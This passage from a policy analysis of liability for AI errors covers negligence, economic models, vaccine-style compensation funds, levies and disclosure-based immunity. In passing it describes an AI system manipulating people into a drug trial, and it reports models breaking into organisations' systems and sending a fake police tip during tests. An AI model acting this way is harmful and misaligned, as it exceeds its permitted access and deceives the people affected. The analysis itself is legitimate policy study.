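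The comprehensive measures would be best for society, since they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and reduce expected harm by another $800 million. Under strict liability, the developer takes only the basic measures, while under negligence it adopts the advanced measures if courts require them. But if courts require the comprehensive measures, the developer does better to take only the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan believes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt even the comprehensive measures, but his own figures show that the incentive is not strong enough.

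Weil would deal with such catastrophes by having courts award punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it reveals a tendency that could do far more damage in another setting, so the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk. If a $1 trillion catastrophe comes with 1,000 such warnings on average, damages of $1 billion per warning would cover it. With only ten warnings, the damages would have to be $100 billion each, which many developers could not pay either. The proposal would also extend punitive damages to developers that had taken reasonable care.

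### Two economic models

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses an economic model to examine whether the developer or the user of an AI tool should pay when a hallucination harms a third party. A typical user in the model is a doctor deciding on a treatment. The tool gives a correct recommendation when it is reliable, and one no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The doctor can pay to check the recommendation, which sometimes exposes a hallucination. The developer can invest in making the tool more reliable, but the doctor cannot see how much it has invested.

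In one of their numerical examples, the treatment is worth 4 units to the doctor. It goes wrong 30% of the time, and then the patient loses 20 units and the doctor loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 units and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these numbers, their formulas imply that a liable doctor will ignore a tool that is reliable less than about 14% of the time. He will check its favourable recommendations if it is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, and trust them without checking above that. If the developer is liable instead, the doctor never checks.

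Making the doctor liable produces the right amount of checking, but the developer then invests nothing, because it can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can see. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable can be the better rule only if it leads him to do worthwhile checks. Once the basic technology is good enough, making the developer liable is always better. They also examine a rule under which the doctor pays unless he checked, which leads to too much checking because doctors check partly to shift the liability.

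Two of their assumptions matter a great deal for real AI systems. They assume that both parties can pay for the harm, which excludes the catastrophes in Ramakrishnan's examples. They also assume that buyers cannot see how accurate the system is. If buyers could, making the doctor liable would produce both the right investment and the right checking. Public tests of hallucination rates already reveal some of this information, which weakens the case for making the developer pay, although a general test says little about a particular hospital's patients. Their model addresses who should pay but does not compare negligence with strict liability for the developer.

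Chen et al. study AI products that can cause third parties both ordinary harm and harm too large for full liability to be practical. The developer chooses how much autonomy to give the AI and how much to spend on research. They find that making the developer pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if research suffers. This supports the idea behind Weil's punitive damages, that courts can use smaller cases to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe. But when the research specifically targets extreme risks, liability alone cannot produce the best outcome, and regulating those risks can do better.

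### Evidence from implants and other industries

Formal models cannot show how strongly real companies respond. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher liability costs did more research and introduced more new products, presumably because they looked for safer designs. At very high levels, the relationship reversed. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. Moderate liability for AI errors might therefore encourage developers to look for ways to prevent those errors, as the strictly liable developer of the dosing tool would.

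Medical implants show what can happen at the other extreme. Around 1990, jaw implants from Vitek, a small American company, failed in large numbers of patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Suppliers rarely lost these suits, but defending them could cost far more than they earned from implant makers, and several stopped selling to those makers. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Patenting of implants fell sharply by comparison, while the suppliers' own patenting of materials did not change significantly. Congress gave suppliers special protection from liability in 1998.

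A model developer resembles DuPont in some ways. It sells a general-purpose product to many industries, may earn little from any one of them, and could forbid medical uses in its terms if hospitals brought too many lawsuits. Hospitals and small software firms would then lose the product, while the developer kept its other customers. Vaccine makers also left their market because of lawsuits.

The comparison has limits. DuPont did not design the implants, whereas a developer decides how its model responds to medical questions and can often make those responses safer. Patents also measure invention, not patients' health, so a fall in patenting could include some implants that nobody should have made. Suppliers withdrew even though they usually won in court, so a negligence rule might not have kept them in the market. A firm that earns very little from a use may leave just to avoid the cost of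 proving that it was careful.

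## Vaccine compensation funds as a model

By 1986, lawsuits over one childhood vaccine had driven most of its American makers out of the market. That year Congress created a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries, which pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The fund covers injuries that happen even when the maker and the doctor have taken proper care. These injuries are the medical equivalent of residual errors, and several proposals would create a similar fund for AI.

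Parents blamed the combined whooping cough vaccine at issue in *Toner* for disabilities and delayed development. As the lawsuits multiplied, two of the three American makers withdrew, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to a shortage. In *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994), the economist Richard Manning attributed most of the vaccine's steep price increase to litigation.

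The lawsuits did not serve families well either. Dorit Reiss notes in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation* that most people who sued the makers lost. Health officials worried that more parents would refuse vaccination if injured children got nothing, and vaccination stops outbreaks only if a large share of the population is vaccinated. Congress therefore gave families an easier way to get compensation and gave makers protection from lawsuits.

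### How the programme works

A tax of 75 cents on each dose funds the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The program covers 16 vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not against the vaccine's manufacturer. The department's Health Resources and Services Administration reviews the medical records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the Secretary. A special master, an officer who works much like a judge, then decides the petition. The law allows only eight special masters nationwide.

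Petitions are easiest to win when the injury appears in the Vaccine Injury Table. The table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must begin, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If a petitioner's injury matches an entry, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the Secretary has to prove otherwise. If it does not match, the petitioner must supply a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury. The petitioner does not have to prove a vaccine defect or negligence in either case.

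The programme excludes minor injuries. According to HHS's rule *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2021), an injury's effects must last more than six months, cause death, or require both a hospital stay and surgery. Successful petitioners receive medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and the estate of someone who died receives $250,000. Congress has not raised the $250,000 amounts since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled. The fund does not pay punitive damages, but it pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if the petition fails, as long as the petition had a reasonable basis and the petitioner acted in good faith.

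A claimant who wants more than $1,000 from a vaccine maker must go through the programme before suing. She can then accept the judgment and give up her right to sue, or reject it and go to court. She can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. But the 1986 Act limits her claims in court. A maker that followed federal rules is generally not liable for an inadequate warning, and it is not liable at all for "unavoidable" side effects.

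### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

Hannah Bruesewitz was a baby when she received Lederle's vaccine in April 1992. Within 24 hours she began to have seizures, and she had more than 100 over the next month. Her doctors eventually diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. A special master denied her parents' petition, but the programme awarded $126,800 for their lawyers' fees and costs. They rejected the judgment and sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, claiming that the vaccine's design was defective.

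The case depended on a sentence in the Act that protects makers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six members of the court, held that this sentence rules out every claim about a vaccine's design. He reasoned that a vaccine without the harmful ingredient would always have avoided the side effect, so "unavoidable" would serve no purpose if courts could consider other designs. He also noted that the sentence mentions manufacturing and warnings but not design, the third kind of product defect. Finally, he argued that makers would hardly have returned to the market if they had to pay the tax and still defend against design claims, which he called the most speculative kind to litigate.

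Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented. In her view, a side effect is unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design would eliminate it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Her test resembles Idaho's version of the comment k exemption. Scalia objected that nobody could say how much extra cost or lost effectiveness would count as a compromise.

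They also disagreed about who would make vaccines safer. Sotomayor doubted that federal agencies could replace the pressure of lawsuits. She also suggested that demand for vaccines hardly depends on price, in which case buyers would bear most of the tax. Scalia replied that Congress had chosen to leave design to the experts. The Act requires HHS to promote safer childhood vaccines, makers and doctors must report side effects, and the FDA can revoke a licence. Mark Geistfeld filed a brief supporting the family.

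For a true residual error, the two readings lead to the same result, because no safer design exists. They differ when the maker could have prevented the injury at a reasonable cost. Scalia's reading protects the maker even then, so an AI fund that copied it would also shield developers from claims about errors they could have prevented with a safer design.

### What the programme has paid

According to HRSA's *Data & Statistics*, the programme had decided 26,670 petitions by 1 August 2026, finding 13,310 compensable and dismissing 13,360. It had paid out $5.67 billion, of which $5.02 billion went to petitioners and most of the rest to lawyers.

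The even split between awards and dismissals is misleading. About a third of all dismissals came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, mostly in petitions blaming vaccines for autism, after special masters had rejected that theory in a series of test cases. In fiscal 2025 the programme compensated 1,049 of 1,307 petitions, or 80%.

Awards are rare, at about two per million doses. Makers distributed about 5.65 billion doses from 2006 to 2024, and 11,050 petitions filed in those years led to compensation. HRSA's summary gives a rate of about one per million, which does not match its own table. The programme's spending over roughly the same period was about 66 cents a dose, so a 75-cent tax was enough. A government can set such a rate sensibly only if it knows how many doses people receive and roughly how many claims will follow.

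The programme has become slower and more contentious than Congress intended. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom criticised its delays and adversarial hearings, and used it as a warning to people who hoped special courts would resolve medical malpractice claims quickly. The Bruesewitz family filed their petition in April 1995 and received the special master's decision in December 2002. Petitions now take two to three years on average, though the Act set a target of 240 days. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 3,400 pending petitions in September 2025. Annual filings had risen by 62% in ten years, while the number of special masters stayed at eight.

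The figures in the table come from HRSA's records of payments, and the averages and percentages are calculated from them.

| Fiscal year | Awards paid | Average payment to petitioner | Lawyers' share of total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 169 | $616,000 | 5% |
| 2005 | 64 | $860,000 | 8% |
| 2015 | 508 | $402,000 | 9% |
| 2025 | 1,037 | $138,000 | 31% |

Smaller injuries explain part of the change in the lawyers' share. The programme began to cover flu vaccine in 2005, and most petitions now concern it. Adults filed 94% of the petitions in a recent period of about 17 months, according to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025). A sore shoulder costs much less to compensate than a child's lifelong disability, but a lawyer may need almost as many hours to prove it. The government also contests many claims that it later pays. Pearlman reports that HHS conceded only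 592 of the 1,452 compensated petitions. The government settled most of the others, paying without accepting that the vaccine was responsible.

The Act helped keep vaccines available, and it may have encouraged research. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Amy Finkelstein studied the fund together with two other policies that made vaccines more profitable: a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare coverage of flu vaccination. Afterward, companies started about two and a half times as many clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases. She found no similar increase in earlier stages of research, so companies seem mainly to have developed ideas they already had. Her estimate combines the three policies, so it does not isolate the effect of protection from lawsuits. It is also weak support for protecting AI developers, who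 are investing heavily without such protection.

### The separate scheme for COVID-19 vaccines

People injured by a COVID-19 vaccine have to use another federal scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers products used in public health emergencies. By June 2026, the program had decided 8,004 claims since 2010 and found 149 eligible for compensation, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and other products accounted for 7,407 of those claims, of which HRSA had found 109 eligible and paid 60.

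| | Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | Scheme covering COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for injury claims | Three years | One year |
| Presumed injuries | Listed for covered vaccines | No COVID-19 table yet |
| Proof without a table entry | More likely than not | "Compelling, reliable, valid" evidence |
| Decision-maker | Special master, with appeals to the courts | HRSA, with no court review |
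| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claims found compensable | 80% in fiscal 2025 | 1.5% of COVID-19 claims decided by June 2026 |

Three quarters of the people whose COVID-19 claims failed had either missed the one-year deadline or not submitted the records that HRSA wanted, so the difference in results is not mainly due to medical judgements. Of the 1,566 claims that remain after excluding those and the ones about products outside the scheme, HRSA found 109 eligible, or 7%, which is still far below 80%. The two groups of claimants have different injuries, so the gap does not measure exactly how much stricter the COVID-19 scheme is. But a person with a good case clearly has a better chance where a table presumes causation and the fund pays for a lawyer.

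The scheme was also unprepared for the pandemic. It received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 related to COVID-19, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024). HRSA had decided only about a quarter of the COVID-19 claims by June 2024. An AI fund could face a similar surge, because a developer can send a faulty update to millions of users in one day. The fund would need reserves and a way to add staff quickly.

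### Who decides what the table contains

The Secretary of HHS can change the childhood programme's injury table by regulation. HHS added shoulder injuries caused by badly placed injections in 2017, published a rule to remove them in January 2021, and rescinded that rule three months later under a new president. HRSA acknowledges that injuries appear in the table for policy reasons as well as scientific ones.

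HHS is planning an injury table for COVID-19 products. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July 2026 that the department would propose one in November and take comments until January 2027, but HHS does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. The Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., once called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made. HHS has not yet named any injuries for the table. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* points out that medical research recognises some, such as myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Listing myocarditis that begins within a suitable period after vaccination would correct a real weakness of the scheme, but listing injuries without good evidence would make the fund pay for illnesses that vaccines did not cause.

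Such a decision could be expensive. News reports have speculated that Kennedy may add autism to the childhood table, according to the Congressional Research Service, although research has not found that vaccines cause it. If 10,000 petitions then succeeded at the programme's average payment of about $378,000, they would cost $3.8 billion, or three quarters of all payments to petitioners since 1988. Opponents could challenge the change in court.

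Reporting can also change what a fund pays for. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes HHS's October 2026 announcement of a new clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. More reports can help researchers find real injuries, but a report of an illness after a vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it. Users' reports to an AI fund would have the same limitation, and developers would probably lobby over every entry in the fund's table.

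### How an AI fund would differ

Proposals for an AI fund include those of Tran (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), and Sie, writing about medical AI. Any such fund would lack at least some of the conditions that made the vaccine fund workable.

A government can tax vaccines by the dose, but an AI model has no equivalent unit. An answer about a recipe carries almost no risk of injury, while an answer about a child's medicine may carry a good deal, and a coding agent may perform thousands of steps for one request. A tax on revenue would be easier to collect, but it would miss free models and charge expensive, careful products the most. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer may not know how often they use it. The problem is smaller for a specialised tool, because a hospital can count the dosing questions its nurses ask and the fund can learn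 how often the answers hurt someone.

The FDA must license a vaccine before it is sold, and the licence specifies how the maker must produce it. Scalia relied on this oversight when he held that juries should not second-guess the design. General-purpose models need no licence, so if Congress gave their developers the same protection, often nobody outside the company would have judged whether the design was reasonably safe. Medical AI is a better candidate, because the FDA already reviews some of it as medical devices. But a developer may want to update its software far more often than a vaccine maker changes its production process.

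Vaccinating a child also helps to protect other children, so the public has a reason to encourage it and owes something to the few children whom vaccines injure. Governments recommend the vaccines and often require them for school. Most people use a chatbot for their own benefit, and no public health programme depends on nearly everyone using one. The argument for compensating victims is stronger when a model injures a third party, but it does not justify protecting the developer.

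A similar bargain would be harder to strike with AI developers. Vaccine makers accepted a tax on their product in exchange for relief from lawsuits that threatened to drive them out of business. Under negligence law, a careful AI developer owes nothing for residual errors, so protection from claims over them would save it little more than the cost of defending those claims. It would gain much more from protection against claims over errors it could have prevented, which *Bruesewitz* gives vaccine makers. A fund limited to residual errors would avoid giving that protection, but its administrators would have to decide which errors were residual. They would need evidence about precautions and alternatives, and reviewing it would remove much of the speed that makes a fund attractive.

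Congress could instead create a fund that preserves the right to sue. The fund would pay basic compensation, and a victim who believed the developer was careless could still sue, repaying the fund if she won. Developers would dislike this version because they would pay the levy and still face lawsuits. Its main advantage is that victims of residual errors would receive something, and victims of careless developers would be no worse off.

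### Which AI harms a table could list

An entry in a table replaces proof of causation with a presumption. It works well if the injury seldom happens for other reasons. The share of injuries that the error caused is

(risk after the error − ordinary risk) ÷ risk after the error.

If a fund presumes that an error caused an injury, it will be right more often than not only when the error more than doubles the ordinary risk of that injury. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients has dangerous bleeding in the week after taking the correct dose of a blood thinner, and 200 in 1,000 do after taking ten times that dose. The overdose then causes 199 of the 200 cases, or 99.5%, and the fund could safely presume causation. Now suppose 8 in 100 patients with a blood clot suffer lasting harm when a doctor diagnoses it at once, and 12 in 100 do when a chatbot first tells them they have a pulled muscle. The delay causes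 only four of the 12 cases, or 33%, so the presumption would be wrong twice as often as it was right.

The child in the hospital would be a difficult case. The model recommended too low a dose of an antibiotic, but some infections cause lasting injury even at the right dose. A table could include her injury only if the dose was so low that it was almost useless, or if the infection was one that nearly always clears up with proper treatment.

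AI errors are easier to trace than vaccine injuries, because a developer or a hospital can record what the model wrote and what the nurse did next, while nobody can see what a vaccine did inside a particular patient. A table might contain the following entries.

| Harm | What records can show | Suitable for a table? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning after the model recommends an overdose | The recommended dose and the dose given | Yes, within a set number of hours or days |
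| Lasting injury after too low a dose | The recommended dose and the dose given | Only for very large errors |
| Loss of files that a coding agent deletes | The agent's commands and the missing files | Yes |
| False statement that a person has a criminal conviction | The statement and the court records | Yes for a fixed sum, but not for a lost job |
| Missed diagnosis | The conversation and the later diagnosis | Usually not |
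| Suicide after conversations with a chatbot | The conversations | No |
| Harm from behaviour nobody had foreseen | Nothing in advance | Only after somebody has observed it |

A fund could compensate a missed diagnosis by paying for part of the injury. In the clot example, it could pay each of the 12 patients a third of her loss, which would cost the same as fully compensating the four whom the delay had harmed. Suicide is less suitable for this approach because people kill themselves for many reasons, and a percentage calculated from other users would be weak evidence about one person. The family would need a hearing to examine the conversations and the rest of the person's life.

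The amount of an award may be harder to put in a table than the cause. If a chatbot falsely says that a job applicant has a criminal conviction, the record proves that the chatbot made the statement, but not that the employer would otherwise have hired him. The fund could pay everyone in his position the same modest sum and require evidence for anything more.

A new kind of harmful AI behaviour would always affect victims before it was listed in the fund's injury table. The vaccine programme lets petitioners prove individually that a vaccine caused an unlisted injury, and an AI fund would need the same option. Because models change so often, a large share of the fund's claims might be unlisted. These claims most resemble ordinary litigation, with experts on both sides arguing about causation.

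### Flat and claims-based levies

The vaccine compensation fund collects 75 cents per dose of every covered vaccine, however many injuries the vaccine causes. According to HRSA, the fund made about 0.4 awards per million doses of hepatitis A vaccine from 2006 to 2024, and about 36 per million doses of plain tetanus vaccine. Manufacturers have little control over some of this difference, because a nurse can injure a patient's shoulder by injecting any vaccine too high in the arm. AI developers have more control over their error rates, so a flat levy would do more to weaken the incentive to improve safety.

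Suppose ten developers sell dosing tools to hospitals, and each tool answers a million questions a year. As in the earlier example, a dose check costs $1 million and reduces a tool's yearly injuries from ten to two. Each injury costs $500,000. A fund pays every injured patient in full, and the patients give up their right to sue.

With a flat levy, the developers share the cost of all injuries equally. If all ten install the check, the fund pays $10 million for 20 injuries and charges $1 an answer. Each developer then spends $1 million on the check and $1 million on the levy. If one of them drops the check, the number of injuries rises to 28 and the levy to $1.40. That developer saves $1 million on the check and pays only $400,000 more in levy, while the other nine together pay $3.6 million more. Every developer has the same reason to drop the check. If they all do, there are 100 injuries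 and each developer pays $5 million, compared with $2 million when they all had the check.

A levy based on each developer's own claims removes this problem. The table shows the total yearly cost to one developer when the other nine have installed the check.

| Type of levy | With the dose check | Without the dose check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| Half flat, half based on own claims | $2 million | $3.2 million |
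| Based entirely on own claims | $2 million | $5 million |

The levy does not have to depend entirely on claims to make the check worthwhile. If a fraction w of it follows the developer's own claims, installing the check reduces its levy by

w × $4 million + (1 − w) × $0.4 million.

This exceeds the $1 million cost of the check when w is greater than one sixth. But a small w gives the developer little reason to look for a better method. Preventing the last two injuries would save the fund $1 million a year. If w were one sixth, the developer would keep only $250,000 of that saving, so it would pay at most $250,000 a year for a method that prevented them. If its levy were based entirely on its own claims, it would pay up to $1 million a year.

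Under a flat levy, a developer's incentive to prevent errors also depends on its market share, because it gets back that share of any savings to the fund. The dose check saves the fund $4 million, so a developer with more than a quarter of the market would install it even under a flat levy. A flat levy therefore does more harm when many small firms build tools on the same model than when the market has two or three large developers.

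Claims-based levies also have problems. Injuries are rare enough for luck to affect what a developer pays. A developer that expects two a year will have four or more in about one year in seven, even if it is just as careful as before. Averaging over five years would help, since the chance of having at least twice the expected number would then be below 1%. But five years is a long time for AI, and a developer might pay more because of injuries caused by a model it had already replaced.

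The levy also reflects only the injuries the fund pays for. Suppose awards are capped at $250,000 and only 40% of injured patients file a claim. Even if a developer's levy depended entirely on its own claims, the dose check would then save it only $800,000 in levy, so the check would no longer be worth $1 million to the developer. Low caps and short deadlines make a fund cheaper, but they also weaken the reason to prevent injuries. If awards cover all losses and every injured patient claims, a levy based entirely on each developer's own claims works much like strict liability, and it could also make a free chatbot refuse health questions it ought to answer.

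Such a levy would also bring developers into the hearings. Vaccine makers have little reason to dispute an individual petition, because the tax stays the same whoever wins. A developer whose levy rose with each award would have good reason to contest claims and withhold its records. The fund could require developers to hand over their logs, and could presume that the model was at fault if they did not, much as courts do under the new European directive.

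Another option is to charge a flat levy for residual errors and let the fund sue developers that were careless. A patient would receive compensation without waiting for the lawsuit, and the developer that left out the dose check would have to repay the fund for the eight injuries the check would have prevented. The agency running the fund would still have to prove negligence, but after handling hundreds of claims about the same model, it would know much more about the model's errors than one patient could, and it could afford to hire experts.

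## Testing, disclosure and conditional immunity

Useful warnings, negligence verdicts and fair levies all depend on someone, usually the developer, having measured how often a model fails. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) takes the common view that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to look and test for risks before release. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued nearly the opposite about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Victims have to prove that a product made them ill, and the manufacturer is best placed to do the research that would prove it, so it can protect itself by not doing that research.

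### Why a developer may prefer not to know

A record of a failed test can hurt a developer in court. It proves the developer knew of the danger, and it helps an injured patient show that the model, rather than a nurse or her illness, caused the injury. If the developer released the model anyway, a jury may add punitive damages.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its hospital tool sometimes confuses two units of weight. If it does, the mistake causes eight serious injuries a year, each costing $500,000. A $200,000 study would show whether the tool has this flaw, and a repair would cost $1 million.

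Without the study, the expected harm to patients is half of $4 million, or $2 million. But only one injured patient in ten can prove that the developer should have found the flaw, so the developer expects to pay $200,000. If it runs the study and finds the flaw, every injured patient could prove their case, so it will pay $1 million for the repair rather than face $4 million in damages. Its expected cost is then $200,000 for the study plus half of the repair cost, or $700,000. The study would prevent $2 million of expected harm for $700,000, but the developer expects to be $500,000 better off without it.

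In theory, negligence law already deals with this, because a careful firm would have run the study and skipping it is therefore negligent under the Hand formula. But negligence is hard to prove when no outsider knows what the study would have found. In the example, the developer would run the study only if patients could win more than 35% of their cases without it.

Recent events show that disclosing an incident can expose a developer to legal action. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) alerted clients to possible liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. An advocacy group then sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats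 From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group wants an injunction rather than money, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, a White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. The task force threatened unspecified consequences for developers that did not, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

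The companies disclosed these incidents, so fear of liability does not always prevent disclosure. But Hugging Face could have made its own breach public even if they had not. Companies have a stronger incentive to stay ignorant of a flaw that nobody else is likely to notice, such as a slightly higher rate of wrong doses.

### Missing logs

Strict liability removes part of the problem. A patient no longer has to show what the developer should have known, so ignorance is no defence. She still has to prove that the tool gave the wrong dose and that the dose injured her. If half the patients can do that, the unexamined flaw costs the developer an expected $1 million a year. That is more than the $700,000 for the study and the possible repair, so the developer runs the study.

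But a strictly liable developer still gains from anything that makes causation harder to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of releasing a model in a form that leaves no usage logs. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every answer, while one that lets hospitals download it may have no record. If the missing logs cut the share of patients who can prove causation from half to a tenth, the developer's expected payment falls back to $200,000, and it will again prefer not to run the study.

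Negligence law deals with missing records better than strict liability does, because a jury can consider how the developer released the product and find it careless to sell a dosing tool that keeps no records. Under strict liability, judges can still penalise a company for destroying evidence, but the duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when the company expects a lawsuit, and a developer that never kept logs has not destroyed any.

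How much this matters depends on who else keeps records. A hospital may prefer a downloaded model because patients' data then stay in the building, and it can log the answers itself. When a stranger uses a downloaded model to attack a server, the public has no such record. The effects of the chemicals Wagner discusses may take decades to appear, whereas a saved conversation can show within minutes what a chatbot told someone. An AI developer therefore has less to gain than a chemical maker from not knowing whether its product caused a harm, and more to gain from not knowing whether it could have prevented one.

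Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully solve the problem, whether judges or legislators make it.

### Penalties, outside testing and protected results

One remedy is to raise damages enough that developers have a reason to test. In the example, where one patient in ten wins, the developer would run the study if courts multiplied damages by more than 3.5. Wagner proposed changing the burden of proof instead. If a manufacturer had skipped basic safety testing and there was a plausible link between its product and the illness, a court would presume that the product caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. Margaret Berger, another law professor, went further in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). She proposed dropping the requirement to prove that a substance can cause the illness, and making companies liable for failing to develop and share important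 information about the substance's risks.

Both proposals would make some companies pay for illnesses they did not cause, and both require a court to decide which tests a company should have run. Courts can manage this for a pesticide because standard tests exist, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and after an injury it is easy to think of the one test that would have revealed the danger. A developer might respond by running many cheap tests, including some unlikely to find anything, so that no one could accuse it of neglect.

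Mandatory outside testing means developers cannot choose whether to be tested. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would make large developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Another bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. These proposals concentrate on disasters, and an auditor checking whether a model helps users make bioweapons will not discover that it gets children's medicine doses wrong. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test. If passing the test became a defence in court, they would have little reason to look for other errors.

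A legislature could instead keep test results out of court. American hospitals have had a similar protection since 2005, when Congress let them send confidential reports about medical errors to patient safety organisations. Lawyers generally cannot use those reports in a lawsuit, but the patient's medical record remains available as evidence. The equivalent for AI would protect a developer's analysis of its errors but let the injured person obtain the conversation logs.

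Protection of this kind removes the penalty for learning about a flaw but gives the developer no reason to fix it. Suppose the developer runs a protected study and finds that its tool confuses the two units. Only one patient in ten can prove a case without the study, so leaving the flaw alone costs the developer an expected $400,000, while the repair costs $1 million. The developer therefore leaves the flaw in place, even though it knows about the eight injuries that the repair would prevent. A company could also send its most damaging documents through the protected channel to hide them.

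Protecting test results works better with a second rule, such as a duty to report serious flaws to a regulator and fix them by a deadline. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on combining approaches to harm from AI agents rather than choosing one.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

A legislature can also offer immunity in return for disclosure or compliance. Drug and device law provides two contrasting precedents. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the case of the musician who lost her forearm, Wyeth argued that federal approval of its label barred a state jury from finding the label inadequate. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3, because federal rules let Wyeth strengthen a warning before seeking approval and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the FDA had limited resources to monitor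 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers knew more about their own products, especially as new risks emerged. The majority thought lawsuits helped uncover hidden dangers and gave companies a reason to disclose them.

A year earlier, the court had reached the opposite result for a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a doctor inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond the pressure on its label. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. A 1976 statute bars states from adding their own safety requirements for devices to the federal ones, and the court held by eight votes to one that this ban covers duties under tort law. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding procedure, which takes the agency about 1,200 hours per application. After approval, the company could not change the design or label in ways that affected safety without the agency's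 permission. Patients can still sue a maker that breaks the federal rules if state law imposes a matching duty.

The two decisions differed mainly because Congress had passed no comparable clause for prescription drugs. They still suggest that immunity makes sense when an agency has examined a particular design and forbids the maker to change it, since the maker then cannot fix what a jury condemns. The developer of a general-purpose model can correct its model without anyone's permission. Even for medical AI, *Riegel* gives limited protection, because most AI devices reach the American market through a quicker procedure that checks mainly whether a device resembles one already on sale, and the court had allowed suits over such devices in 1996.

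Conditions on immunity can be hard to enforce, as Michigan's drug liability law shows. From 1996 until 2024, the state protected makers of FDA-approved drugs from product liability suits unless they had withheld or misrepresented information that the agency required. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that a patient could use this exception only if the FDA itself had found the fraud. Patients who suspected that a company had hidden a danger then depended on the FDA to uncover it, even though the company might have misled the agency. An AI law that made immunity conditional on honest disclosure would need to specify who could prove dishonesty and how.

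### The American bills

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would exempt a developer from liability for its model's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish the specification that guides the model's behaviour and a model card describing how the model was trained and evaluated. It must also document the model's known limitations and failures, and update all this documentation within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. NBC News reports that the bill does not protect developers who are reckless or commit wilful misconduct.

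The bill turns the learned intermediary idea into an immunity. It would give lawyers and hospitals better information than a general notice that models make mistakes, but it would also protect careless developers. A developer that documented its tool's dosing errors but left out the $1 million dose check could be immune for all ten injuries, unless the omission was reckless. If the nurse or doctor had been careful, the child would have no claim against anyone. Because the duty is to disclose *known* failures, a developer that runs few tests has less to disclose. Requiring developers to run specified tests and disclose error rates for each professional use would reduce that problem.

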